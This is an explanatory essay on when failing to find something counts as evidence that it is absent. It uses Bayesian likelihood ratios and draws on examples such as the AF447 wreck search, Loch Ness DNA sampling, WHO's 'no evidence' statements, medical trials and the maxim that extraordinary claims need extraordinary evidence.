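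They still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map on the assumption that neither had worked. In April 2011 a new sonar search found the wreck within a week, in an area the ships had covered thoroughly in 2009. Investigators recovered one beacon, still attached to its data recorder, and it gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery. The statistician Alan Welsh points out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would not have found the plane if they had treated the area searched in 2009 as cleared.

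Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that analysts should calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together, because silence is evidence about both. Assuming the beacons survived or failed together, there was a 20% chance that they were already dead when the search began. If the wreck was in range, the chance of silence was 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the chance that the beacons were dead, given the silence, was 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. The analysts had reasoned similarly about the first six days after the crash, when planes and ships found no debris. This was so unlikely on their assumptions that they thought there was a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

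Repeated failures to find something can also put an upper limit on how common it is likely to be, without showing that it doesn't exist. In *What if we find nothing?* (2025), Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues consider future telescopes that survey rocky planets for signs of life and see none. With perfect observations, astronomers would need about 40 blank results to be 99.9% sure that no more than a fifth of such planets have the feature they are looking for, and about 80 to be equally sure that no more than a tenth do. Real observations would provide weaker evidence. If each planet had a 25% chance of not being the right kind, 40 blank results would count as only 30. Sagan was right that results like these can't show that we are alone, but they would be evidence against the view that life is common.

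### Fossils and fishing nets

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober examines the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, using the rule that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. His main example is intermediate fossils. If finding a fossil halfway in form between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be evidence that they don't. Sober accepts this, and suggests reading the slogan charitably to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

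Failing to find an intermediate fossil is weak evidence against shared ancestry if such fossils are rarely preserved and found. Suppose, for illustration, that the intermediate form certainly existed if the two species share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if they don't. Let a be the chance that a form that did exist left a fossil and that somebody dug it up. Finding the fossil has a likelihood ratio of a / 0.5a, which is 2 whatever a is. Not finding it has a ratio of (1 − a) / (1 − 0.5a). If a is 0.01, that ratio is 0.995, so not finding the fossil is almost no evidence against shared ancestry. If a were 0.9, the ratio would be 0.18, and not finding it would be much stronger evidence.

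Sober also discusses an example from the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes in a lake, and every fish in the net is more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net are so wide that anything smaller swims through, the catch would contain only long fish whatever else was in the lake. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the absence of small fish from the net is no evidence about whether the lake has any.

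Statisticians wear the slogan on T-shirts, and Strevens finds it odd that they would mean something that contradicts it. He proposes that they are talking about objective evidence, whose strength scientists can agree on. If an expedition finds an intermediate fossil, everyone must accept that the animal existed, however likely they thought the find was. If it finds nothing, everyone can agree that this counts against the animal's existence to some degree, but the degree depends on p, which in turn depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been preserved and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will give different probabilities to all of these, so they won't be able to tell whether the animal probably never existed or they haven't looked nearly hard enough.

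On this reading, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless someone had searched everywhere. Strevens acknowledges this, but says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and that it may go a little too far. It does seem to go too far when people can estimate p from experience, as the analysts did with records of how beacons had fared in earlier crashes. Scientists don't have to agree on p exactly, either. If some put p at 0.6 and others at 0.9, and q is close to 0, they can all accept that finding nothing cuts the odds by a factor of at least 2.5.

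### Rejecting a claim for lack of a good argument

People also treat a lack of arguments as a reason for disbelief. In a posthumous 1971 book, the philosopher N. R. Hanson wrote that he had seen no good argument for God's existence, and that this was itself a good argument against it. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (2017), Eva and Hartmann work out when such an inference is valid, adapting an earlier model of how scientists may gain confidence in a theory when nobody can find an alternative to it. They use God's existence only as an illustration.

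In their model, the person doesn't learn that there are no good arguments for H. They learn only "I have not yet found a good argument for H", which is a fact about how their search has gone. They are unsure how many good arguments exist. The model then needs three more assumptions:

- H is more probable the more good arguments there are for it.
- The more good arguments there are, the less likely it is that the person has found none.
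- If the person knew how many good arguments there were, the fact that they hadn't found one would tell them nothing further about H.

Given these assumptions, Eva and Hartmann prove that finding no good argument lowers the probability of H. For example, suppose there are either no good arguments for H or three, with equal probability, and H has a 20% chance of being true in the first case and 80% in the second. The probability of H then starts at 50%. If there were three arguments, the person would have had a 60% chance of finding at least one by now. They have found none, so the chance that there are any falls from 50% to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, and the probability of H falls to about 37%. The likelihood ratio of silence gives the same result, with p = 0.48 and q = 0.12.

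The assumptions can fail. Someone who has never read a book on the subject is unlikely to have found an argument, however many there are, so they learn very little from not finding one. The last assumption fails for some claims, such as the claim that a secret society suppresses all the arguments for its own existence. Even if three good arguments existed, failing to find them would be more likely if the society were real.

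Eva and Hartmann also discuss the objection that people could use the same reasoning in reverse, so that someone who has found no good argument against God could conclude that God probably exists. They agree that a person who counts only the missing arguments on one side is ignoring relevant evidence. They reply that some people may have views about possible arguments for a hypothesis and none about possible arguments against it, and that Hanson thought this was the proper attitude to existence claims. For him, an argument that there are no green goblins is just the observation that nobody has a good reason to believe in them. But mathematicians reject a largest prime because they have a direct proof that there isn't one, not because nobody has argued well for it. Hanson's asymmetry may hold for goblins, but it can't hold for existence claims in general, and Eva and Hartmann themselves call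 it controversial.

### How convincing people find arguments from ignorance

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic textbooks often list this as a fallacy. Senator Joseph McCarthy made such an argument when he accused someone of being a communist on the grounds that nothing in the files disproved it. But Pigliucci and Boudry note that the same form of argument can be reasonable, as when a biologist discovers a new species and assumes that it uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise.

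Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tested whether people can distinguish good and bad arguments from negative evidence. In their first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues in which one character tried to persuade another about a subject such as privatising public transport. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The researchers varied whether the argument was for a positive or a negative conclusion, how reliable its source was, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion.

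| What varied | Average rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Source | reliable: 5.58 | unreliable: 3.21 |
| Conclusion | positive: 4.53 | negative: 4.27 |
| Listener's earlier belief | stronger: 4.47 | weaker: 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but only the reliability of the source had a large effect. The prediction that positive arguments are stronger holds for many tests but not all. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones. A positive result makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76% likely that the drug is safe. With a test that catches nearly every toxic drug but also flags many safe ones, the negative result would be stronger.

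The second experiment tested the form of argument that looks worst, as in "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Hahn and colleagues suspected that the strength of such an argument depends on how complete the record is. For example, if Smith hasn't said he'll miss the staff picnic, that is weak evidence that he's coming when nobody has replied yet, but strong evidence when everybody has. They gave 72 students arguments based on a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, a train timetable and a patient's hospital notes. Each student saw one form of argument for each record.

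Arguments of the ghost form got an average rating of 3.36. This is significantly above zero, as Hahn and colleagues point out, but zero was the bottom of the scale, so almost any spread of answers would be. The differences between records are more informative. In the library case, students gave 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it wasn't, but only 4.0 to the argument that it was missing because the catalogue didn't say it was there. So the form of the argument doesn't determine how convincing people find it. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports a similar result from two later experiments, in which people's judgments about absences depended on how surprising the absences were, as a simple Bayesian model predicts.

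Some writers say the ghost argument is faulty because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this names the fault without explaining it. Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason for a conclusion, and someone who gives a good reason hasn't shifted the burden, so a critic first has to explain why the reason is bad in this case. They argue that it is bad because ghosts were improbable to start with and nobody has a test that would be likely to detect one.

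Language models have trouble with incomplete records. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested models from three families on pairs of questions with identical facts, changing only whether the record covered everything the question asked about. For example, if a full index of a conference's papers has no matching title, the answer is no, but if the first twenty results of a keyword search have none, the answer is unknown. The models often wrongly answered no when the record was incomplete, especially when they had to infer this from the type of source.

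### The DNA of Loch Ness

In 2018 the geneticist Neil Gemmell and his team looked for the Loch Ness monster by collecting about 250 water samples from the loch, some from near the bottom. Animals leave DNA in water when they shed skin, scales and waste, and the team compared the DNA in the samples with databases of known species. The University of Otago (2019) announced that the team had found no sign of a plesiosaur or anything related to one, and no shark, catfish or sturgeon DNA. They found eel DNA almost everywhere.

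To apply the formula, let H be the claim that a population of large reptiles was living in the loch when the team sampled it. Suppose that p, the chance of detecting reptile DNA if H is true, was 0.9, and that q, the chance of a false signal, was 0.01. Both values are assumed, not measured. The likelihood ratio for finding no reptile DNA is then about 0.1. Someone who gave H a 50% chance before the sampling should now give it about 9%, and someone who gave it one in a thousand should now give it about one in 9,900.

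Some evidence supports a high p. According to Illumina's *If there is a monster in Loch Ness* (2025), published by the company that donated much of the sequencing, the team detected all 13 species of fish known to live in the loch. But those fish are presumably much more numerous than any monster, and a few hundred litres is a tiny part of the loch. If p were only 0.5, the ratio would be about 0.5, and the person who started at 50% should still be at 34%. Popular Science's *New DNA evidence may prove what the Loch Ness Monster really is* reports that the team also took 36 samples from five nearby lochs with no monster legend. These samples bear on q, because they would help to expose a signal that came from ordinary wildlife or contamination.

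Believers told Gemmell that he had come at the wrong time of year, or that "Nessie was on holiday." This objection isn't absurd, because the team took all its samples in one summer, so they could all have missed the animals for the same reason. If there was a 50% chance that the animals were away, then p, the chance of detecting them if they exist, falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and finding nothing cuts the odds that they exist by a little less than half. Taking more samples in the same week wouldn't address the objection, but sampling throughout the year would help, and Gemmell has proposed a system that would collect samples continuously.

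Gemmell said in 2019 that the survey had found so much eel DNA that he couldn't rule out a giant eel. But the DNA doesn't show how big the eels were, and many ordinary eels would also produce a lot of it. The team could expect the same result with or without a giant eel, so the result's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the survey leaves the giant eel about as probable as it was before. Gemmell now thinks there probably isn't one.

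### Fossil gaps, qi and claims that leave no trace

Creationists cite missing intermediate fossils as evidence against evolution, and sceptics cite the lack of any trace of qi as evidence against the theory behind acupuncture, which describes qi as energy that flows through the body along paths called meridians. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that only the sceptics' inference is sound. Fossils form only in rare conditions, so palaeontologists should expect to find few intermediate forms even if evolution is true. To use the gaps as evidence, a creationist would have to show that those fossils are much more likely to be found than scientists think. If qi exists, however, it should have a biological mechanism and measurable effects, and medical science should have detected them by now.

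A believer in qi could answer that it, too, leaves few traces. Pigliucci and Boudry would accept such an explanation if there were some independent reason to believe it. Geologists have such a reason for fossils, because they don't need to assume anything about evolution to study how rarely bones survive. Ufologists who say governments have hidden the evidence usually have no reason to think so except that the evidence is missing.

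Some claims rule out traces altogether. Suppose the believing friend explains the missing wreckage by saying that the aliens erase every trace of their visits. Finding nothing then cannot count against his claim, but no discovery can count in its favour either, because p and q are both 0 for any trace that anyone might look for.

The new version was also less probable from the start, because it requires aliens to visit and to clean up perfectly. Suppose the initial chances were 9% for ordinary visitors, 1% for visitors who erase everything, and 90% for no visitors. If people would have found traces of ordinary visitors 90% of the time and have found none, the chance of visitors of any kind falls from 10% to about 2%. Visitors who erase everything now make up more than half of that 2%, which may be why believers so often end up defending them. But no visitors is still 90 times as likely as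 visitors who erase everything, just as it was before anyone looked. The lights in the sky can't improve those odds, since aliens who erased every trace of their visits wouldn't have left any lights.

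## What can "there is no evidence" mean?

The doubting friend might sum up his case by saying that there is no evidence of alien visitors. Experts use the same phrase constantly. Braithwaite (2020), in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, an article that first appeared in 2013, counted 3,055 uses of "there is no evidence to suggest" in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. EBM is evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on research and above all on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Braithwaite's complaint is that the phrase is "ambiguous while seeming precise". People use it to say at least five things:

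- Nobody has looked.
- Someone looked, and the result was inconclusive.
- A good search found nothing.
- There is evidence, but not of the accepted kind.
- There is strong evidence that the claim is false.

A listener who thought a claim was 50% likely should stay at 50% if nobody has looked for evidence, and drop almost to zero if there is strong evidence against it. If there is good evidence but of the wrong kind, the listener might reasonably go up to 99%.

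### Nobody has looked

Braithwaite points out that there is no evidence to suggest that ambulances save more people with severe internal bleeding than taxis do, or that looking both ways before crossing a street prevents deaths. Both statements are correct if "evidence" means a formal test in a large enough study, because nobody has run one. But the lack of such a study is a very bad reason to call a taxi instead of an ambulance.

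In April 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) used the phrase about something untested. Some governments were considering "immunity passports", which would let people with covid antibodies travel or go back to work. WHO's *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020) said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies were safe from a second infection. Further down, it explained that no study had yet tested this in humans. Most studies had found antibodies in people who had recovered, though some of those people had very low levels of neutralising antibodies. WHO worried that people who believed they were immune would ignore public health advice, and concluded that nobody could yet guarantee that a passport would be accurate.

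The sentence caused alarm when it spread on social media. The next day, WHO clarified that it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that would give them some protection, but it didn't yet know how strong that protection would be or how long it would last (UN News, 2020).

Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, note that the original sentence could mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they hadn't looked yet. They argue that this ambiguity let WHO suggest that immunity was unlikely without predicting it. Anyone who read both pages of the brief would have known which meaning was right. But the brief didn't say that WHO expected some protection, which was probably what most readers wanted to know.

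### Someone looked, and the result was inconclusive

By convention, medical researchers call a difference between two treatments statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the treatments were equally good. They often call a trial that misses this threshold "negative". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object that this word implies the trial has shown that there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

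One example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and injections that seal the vein. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

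Altman and Bland calculate that this trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed enough to matter to patients. If the treatments were equally good, it would still have had a 5% chance of a significant result by luck. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely either way, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.

A made-up trial shows how a result can miss significance and still leave room for a large benefit. Suppose 100 patients get the standard treatment and 20 die, while another 100 get a new drug and 14 die. The drug group has 6 fewer deaths per 100. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance from one such trial to another, is

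√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

6 ± 1.96 × 5.3, or about −4 to +16.

The trial's confidence interval runs from 4 extra deaths per 100 patients to 16 fewer. Because the interval includes zero, the result isn't significant, and a journalist could truthfully write that the trial found "no evidence", in the statistical sense, that the drug saves lives. Yet the trial is weak evidence in the drug's favour, because 14 deaths in 100 are about 1.5 times as probable if the drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 10% as if it does nothing. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely should now think it 60% likely that the drug halves the death rate.

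Now suppose the trial had 2,000 patients in each group, with 400 deaths on the standard treatment and 396 on the drug. This difference isn't significant either, so the same headline would fit both trials. But here the interval runs only from about −2 to +3, which rules out a benefit of 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

Treating inconclusive trials as failures can hide a treatment's benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of the trials had statistically significant results, so counting the other 19 as failures would have made the treatment look ineffective. When researchers combined the data, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the lack of significance in most of the individual trials for a long delay in recognising streptokinase's value.

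### A good search found nothing

A journal article called "The Fluctuating Female Vote" linked women's politics to their menstrual cycles. Isabel Scott and Nicholas Pound tried to replicate the result and reported "no evidence of a relationship" between changes in fertility and conservatism. They put it more bluntly in their title, "Menstrual Cycle Phase Does Not Predict Political Conservatism". In *Being polite vs saying what we really think*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) presents their paper as a definitive refutation of the original article.

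Burton, writing for the medical research network Cochrane UK, says that when a large body of evidence covers many patients and shows no detectable difference, reviewers may conclude that for practical purposes a treatment "does not work". Any effect it has must be trivially small.

It can be hard to tell whether a search was good enough for this. On 12 January 2020, WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice about the outbreak in China, stated that there was "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" of the new coronavirus. It attributed a slightly different statement to the Chinese government, that there was no clear evidence that the virus passed "easily" from person to person. Most of the 41 confirmed cases were people who worked at or often visited one seafood market in Wuhan. The authorities had followed 763 close contacts, including health workers, and reported no further infections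 among them.

If each of the 763 contacts had even a 1% chance of catching the virus and being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding no cases would be less than 1 in 2,000. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the virus rarely spread to them, but only if the follow-up would have caught the infections. Two days later, WHO's risk assessment called for more investigation, partly to find out whether there were undetected cases with mild or no symptoms.

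On 14 January, WHO also tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". It told a press briefing the same day that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", according to its timeline of the pandemic (WHO, 2020). An earlier timeline (WHO, 2020) adds that WHO's technical lead said such spread would not be surprising, given experience with SARS, MERS and other respiratory diseases. Health officials in Wuhan also said they couldn't rule out limited spread, according to a translation in *When did the WHO decide there was evidence of human-to-human transmission*, a question-and-answer page.

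WHO's regional office reported evidence of limited spread between people on 19 January, and two days later said that infections among health workers had strengthened that evidence. By 23 January, WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) said that transmission between people "is occurring". The tweet accurately reported what the Chinese investigators had told WHO, but it left out that WHO's experts already thought such spread quite plausible, and that nobody knew how many infections the investigators would have missed.

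### Evidence of the wrong kind

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003) is a satire on colleagues who criticise treatments for having only observational evidence. Smith and Pell searched four databases, websites and citation lists for randomised trials of parachutes in free fall and found none. They suggest that the most radical of these critics take part in a double-blind, placebo-controlled crossover trial, in which every participant would at some point jump without a parachute.

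The search was thorough, but only for one kind of evidence. People know that parachutes work because they know what happens to people who fall from a great height without one. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* makes the same complaint in earnest, arguing that doctors sometimes say there is no evidence when they have excluded the existing evidence because it didn't come from randomised trials.

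Fifteen years later, Yeh and colleagues ran the trial and reported it in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). Of the 92 aircraft passengers they approached, 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. These volunteers jumped from stationary aircraft, from an average height of 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or had a major injury, so parachutes made no significant difference. The passengers who didn't take part were at an average of 9,146 metres and moving at 800 kilometres an hour.

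No one gets badly hurt falling 0.6 metres, with or without a parachute, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1. When people already believe in a treatment, a trial may attract only those who have little to gain from it, and so find no benefit. A trial of the accepted kind can therefore be much weaker evidence than plain observation.

### Strong evidence against

Some doctors have used the parachute joke to defend treatments they think are too obviously good to need a trial. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* looks at what happened when researchers tested such treatments anyway. One was hydroxychloroquine, which some doctors promoted against covid. Researchers ran randomised trials both in people who had been near an infected person and in patients with mainly mild or moderate illness. The review classes the claim that the drug helped as refuted, though a 2020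 article had called the trials unreliable.

Several good searches that find nothing can together refute a claim, so no sharp line separates one such search from strong evidence against the claim. But a doctor who says only that there is "no evidence" for a drug that has failed in trials tells the patient much too little, because the patient may think the drug has not yet been tested.

### Untested or refuted?

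The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this confusion makes the phrase a warning sign of bad science communication. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty*, he says that science communicators use the same words for a claim that is "super plausible" but unchecked and for one they have "hard-and-fast evidence" against. He calls this "utterly corrosive" to trust in science journalism. Readers who learn that "no evidence" often means "false" will wrongly dismiss the plausible claims, while those who notice that some of these claims turn out to be true may stop believing the real refutations.

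Alexander found a new example the day after he published this. In late 2021 people hoped that Omicron, then a new covid variant, would be less deadly than earlier ones, and the Financial Times reported that there was "no evidence" of this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, the newspaper meant that one study had failed to reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus probability that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, but it soon recovered and reached 80%.

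The forecasters' odds fell from about 2.6:1 to 1.7:1. If the study was their only reason for changing them, they treated it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.66. That is a sensible adjustment for one inconclusive study of a complicated question, and far weaker than a refutation would justify. But they also had other evidence. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that the newspaper's own article mentioned hopeful reports from doctors in South Africa.

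Some people probably say "no evidence" deliberately, to make "no peer-reviewed trial has proved this" sound like "this is false". Harsher critics take any use of the phrase as a sign of this kind of bluffing, but there is also a lot of honest confusion. *"No evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality* retells the story of a cancer patient whose doctor said there was no evidence that more chemotherapy would help. When a relative asked whether many studies had found no benefit or whether there weren't enough studies to tell, the doctor didn't understand the difference.

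The phrase causes confusion partly because scientists and the public understand "evidence" differently. Sotala (2013), in *What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence*, imagines someone telling a scientist about a wonderful new way to lose weight. When the scientist replies that there is no scientific evidence for it, she means roughly that it might work, but the successes could be coincidence and it is very hard to find out. Her answer is fair, but she would do better to explain all of this.

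### In defence of the phrase

Doctors need a default for treatments that nobody has tested. If the default is not to treat, anyone who wants to intervene must first show a benefit, and "there is no evidence" is a quick way to tell them that they haven't. Altman and Bland agree that it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment when there is no positive evidence for it. Braithwaite agrees when the treatment could do harm or use a lot of resources, but thinks it can make sense to use a cheap, harmless treatment if experience suggests that it helps.

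Experience is also unreliable, however. BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013), a blog post that welcomes Braithwaite's article, reports a colleague's reply that the three most dangerous words for clinicians are "In my experience". The review of parachute comparisons found 14 supposedly obvious treatments that researchers had tested. Trials supported five, refuted seven and gave mixed results for two. The most effective treatment helped 44 more patients in every 100, which is a large benefit for a medicine but far smaller than a parachute's. Doctors may be more likely to make the comparison when a treatment is being challenged, so these 14 could be worse than average. But *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 reversals, meaning trials that contradicted an established medical practice.

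These figures are a good reason to demand trials, but they don't justify the phrase, because a rule about what to prescribe isn't a statement about what is likely to be true. A doctor can think an untested drug will probably work and still refuse to prescribe it until someone has run a trial. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, want medicine to be stricter about both ineffective and untested treatments, but they still distinguish "contradicted" practices from "unproven" ones.

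The defence also depends on which claim the phrase is attached to. Saying "there is no evidence that this drug works" protects patients from an untested drug, but saying "there is no evidence that this chemical is harmful" leaves people exposed to an untested chemical. In 1995 Altman and Bland gave examples of such reassurances, including ones about pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of mad cow disease from cattle, and asked whether anyone should be comfortable with them. The answer depends partly on the consequences of acting too early or too late.

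### What a clear report would say

Altman and Bland recommend asking first whether there is any information at all. If there is, the next things to look for are the size of the effect and its confidence interval, which a bare statement about significance doesn't give. Braithwaite would have doctors replace "there is no evidence" with one of four other phrases: the evidence is inconclusive and we don't know what is best; it is inconclusive, but my experience or other knowledge points one way; this has been proven to have no benefit; or this is a close call, with risks that outweigh the benefits for some patients but not for others.

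A clear report would therefore state what people searched, how likely they were to find an effect if there was one, and how large an effect they can now rule out. Where there are other grounds for an opinion, it would give those as well. Most of the examples above need only another sentence or two:

| Subject | A clearer report |
|---|---|
| Immunity after covid, April 2020 | Nobody has tested whether antibodies prevent a second infection. We expect some protection, but don't know how much or for how long. |
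| Octreotide | We compared 100 patients and needed 1,800. The cure rates could differ by as much as 20 percentage points. |
| Spread of the new coronavirus, 14 January 2020 | Investigators followed 763 contacts and reported no infections, but may have missed mild ones. Similar viruses spread between people, so this one may too. |
| Parachutes | Nobody has run a randomised trial from a dangerous height. We know from other evidence that parachutes save lives. |
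| Hydroxychloroquine for covid | Researchers tested it in randomised trials, and it didn't help. |

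## What makes a claim extraordinary, and how much evidence is enough?

Suppose the believing friend finds good witnesses, an airline pilot and two passengers who say that a silver spacecraft flew beside their plane for a minute. The doubting friend would have believed them at once if they had reported a weather balloon, but he wants more evidence for a spacecraft. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." The believer may fairly ask who decides what is extraordinary and how much evidence would be enough.

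The idea is much older than Sagan. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs. Witnesses can lie or make mistakes, he reasoned, and the less probable an event is, the more likely it is that a lie or mistake explains the report. He called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls is extraordinary because we sort the balls into white and black. Drawing number 475,813 from a million numbered balls is just as improbable, but it seems ordinary because we have no reason to put that number in a class of its own.

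Both believers and sceptics used versions of the maxim. In *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, Loxton (2012) found one in an 1824 attack on the Quakers and almost exactly Sagan's words in a 1911 book in favour of spirit photography, whose author believed he was supplying the evidence. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in a letter to *Parapsychology Review* that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." He compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. Scientists accept the first report with less support because the second would force them to rebuild their view of nature, even though the first witness may be lying and the second telling the truth. Sagan's version appeared in the Washington Post in December 1977, according to *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a message on a mailing list about American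 English. Sagan's book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos* made it famous.

### What the odds require

Bayes' rule gives the maxim a precise meaning. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, a post on the blog Secular Frontier, defines an extraordinary claim as one that is extremely improbable given what we already know. Evidence is then extraordinary if it is so much more probable under the claim than under its rivals that it makes up for the claim's low prior probability. If the prior odds are one to a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million brings the claim to even odds. Raising its probability to 95% takes a ratio of 19 million.

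Ordinary evidence can support an extraordinary claim if there is enough of it. Suppose a woman says that she can always sense whether a face-down card is red or black, and we start by giving her claim odds of one to a million. Someone shuffles the pack before each attempt. A correct answer is certain if she has the power and 50% likely if she is guessing, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Twenty correct answers in a row have a ratio of 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is enough to reach even odds. Any twenty independent pieces of evidence that each favour a claim by 2 to 1 would have the same effect.

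A single sentence can also provide evidence this strong. In the blog post *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling someone his name. The prior odds that a given stranger is called Mark Xu are at most about one to a million. After hearing him say it, the other person would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence showed that name. Moving the odds that far requires a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

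That number is plausible, though it surprised some of Xu's readers and one of them called the argument disingenuous. For the statement to be false, a stranger with some other name would have to lie or joke, and then pick "Mark Xu" from all the names he could have given. One commenter pointed out that "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister, would be different. Few people have that name either, but a joker is much more likely to choose it. So an ordinary statement can be enough to support a claim with a tiny prior, as long as people rarely make that statement falsely. Another reader suggested that the claims we call extraordinary usually have priors far below one in a million, which is probably true of claims about floating men.

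### The ceiling set by error and fraud

The card experiment has a flaw. The woman might be peeking, and then she would get every card right without any special power. Let e be the probability of getting the same result through error or fraud if the claim is false. The probability of the result if the claim is false is then at least e, and its probability if the claim is true is at most 1. So

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / e.

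If there is one chance in a thousand that she has a reliable way to cheat, ten correct guesses have a likelihood ratio of about 506, and twenty have a ratio of about 999. Forty have a ratio of almost exactly 1,000, and more guesses can't raise it any higher. A claim that started with a probability of one in a million can therefore reach only about one in a thousand. If the experimenters cut the chance of cheating to one in ten million by putting the cards in another building, the same twenty guesses would have a ratio of about 950,000.

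This is why stricter controls can help more than a larger experiment. In Truzzi's *On the Extraordinary* (1978), parapsychologists complain that their controls are already better than those in most of experimental psychology, and the critic answers, "Of course!" They need better controls because they are trying to establish something less probable.

Only errors that would produce this particular result matter. In a discussion of Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Nobody could then become more than 99.9% sure of a stranger's name by looking at a licence. But a licence that says "Mark Xu" would still have a likelihood ratio of about a billion, because for it to be false, the stranger would have to be a thief (one in a thousand) and have stolen that particular name (one in a million).

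In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, and these had travelled 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive 60 nanoseconds sooner. The team had detected more than 15,000 neutrinos and calculated that the discrepancy was six standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in a billion tries.

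If chance had been the only other explanation, the likelihood ratio could have been as high as 66 million, and a physicist who initially put the probability that the neutrinos had travelled faster than light at one in a million should have become almost certain that they had. But if there was one chance in a thousand that an unnoticed timing fault would make the neutrinos appear to arrive about this early, the ratio was at most 1,000, and the physicist should have raised that probability only to about one in a thousand.

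The OPERA team asked other physicists to look for mistakes, and repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long to know more precisely when the particles had left CERN. About 20 neutrinos from these pulses also seemed to arrive early. But both measurements used the same clock in Italy, so the repeat couldn't expose a fault in it. In February 2012 the team reported two possible faults, according to Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). One, in an oscillator that helped to time-stamp the events, would have made the neutrinos look slower than they were. The other, in the connection of a fibre-optic cable that brought the GPS signal to OPERA's master clock, would have made them look faster.

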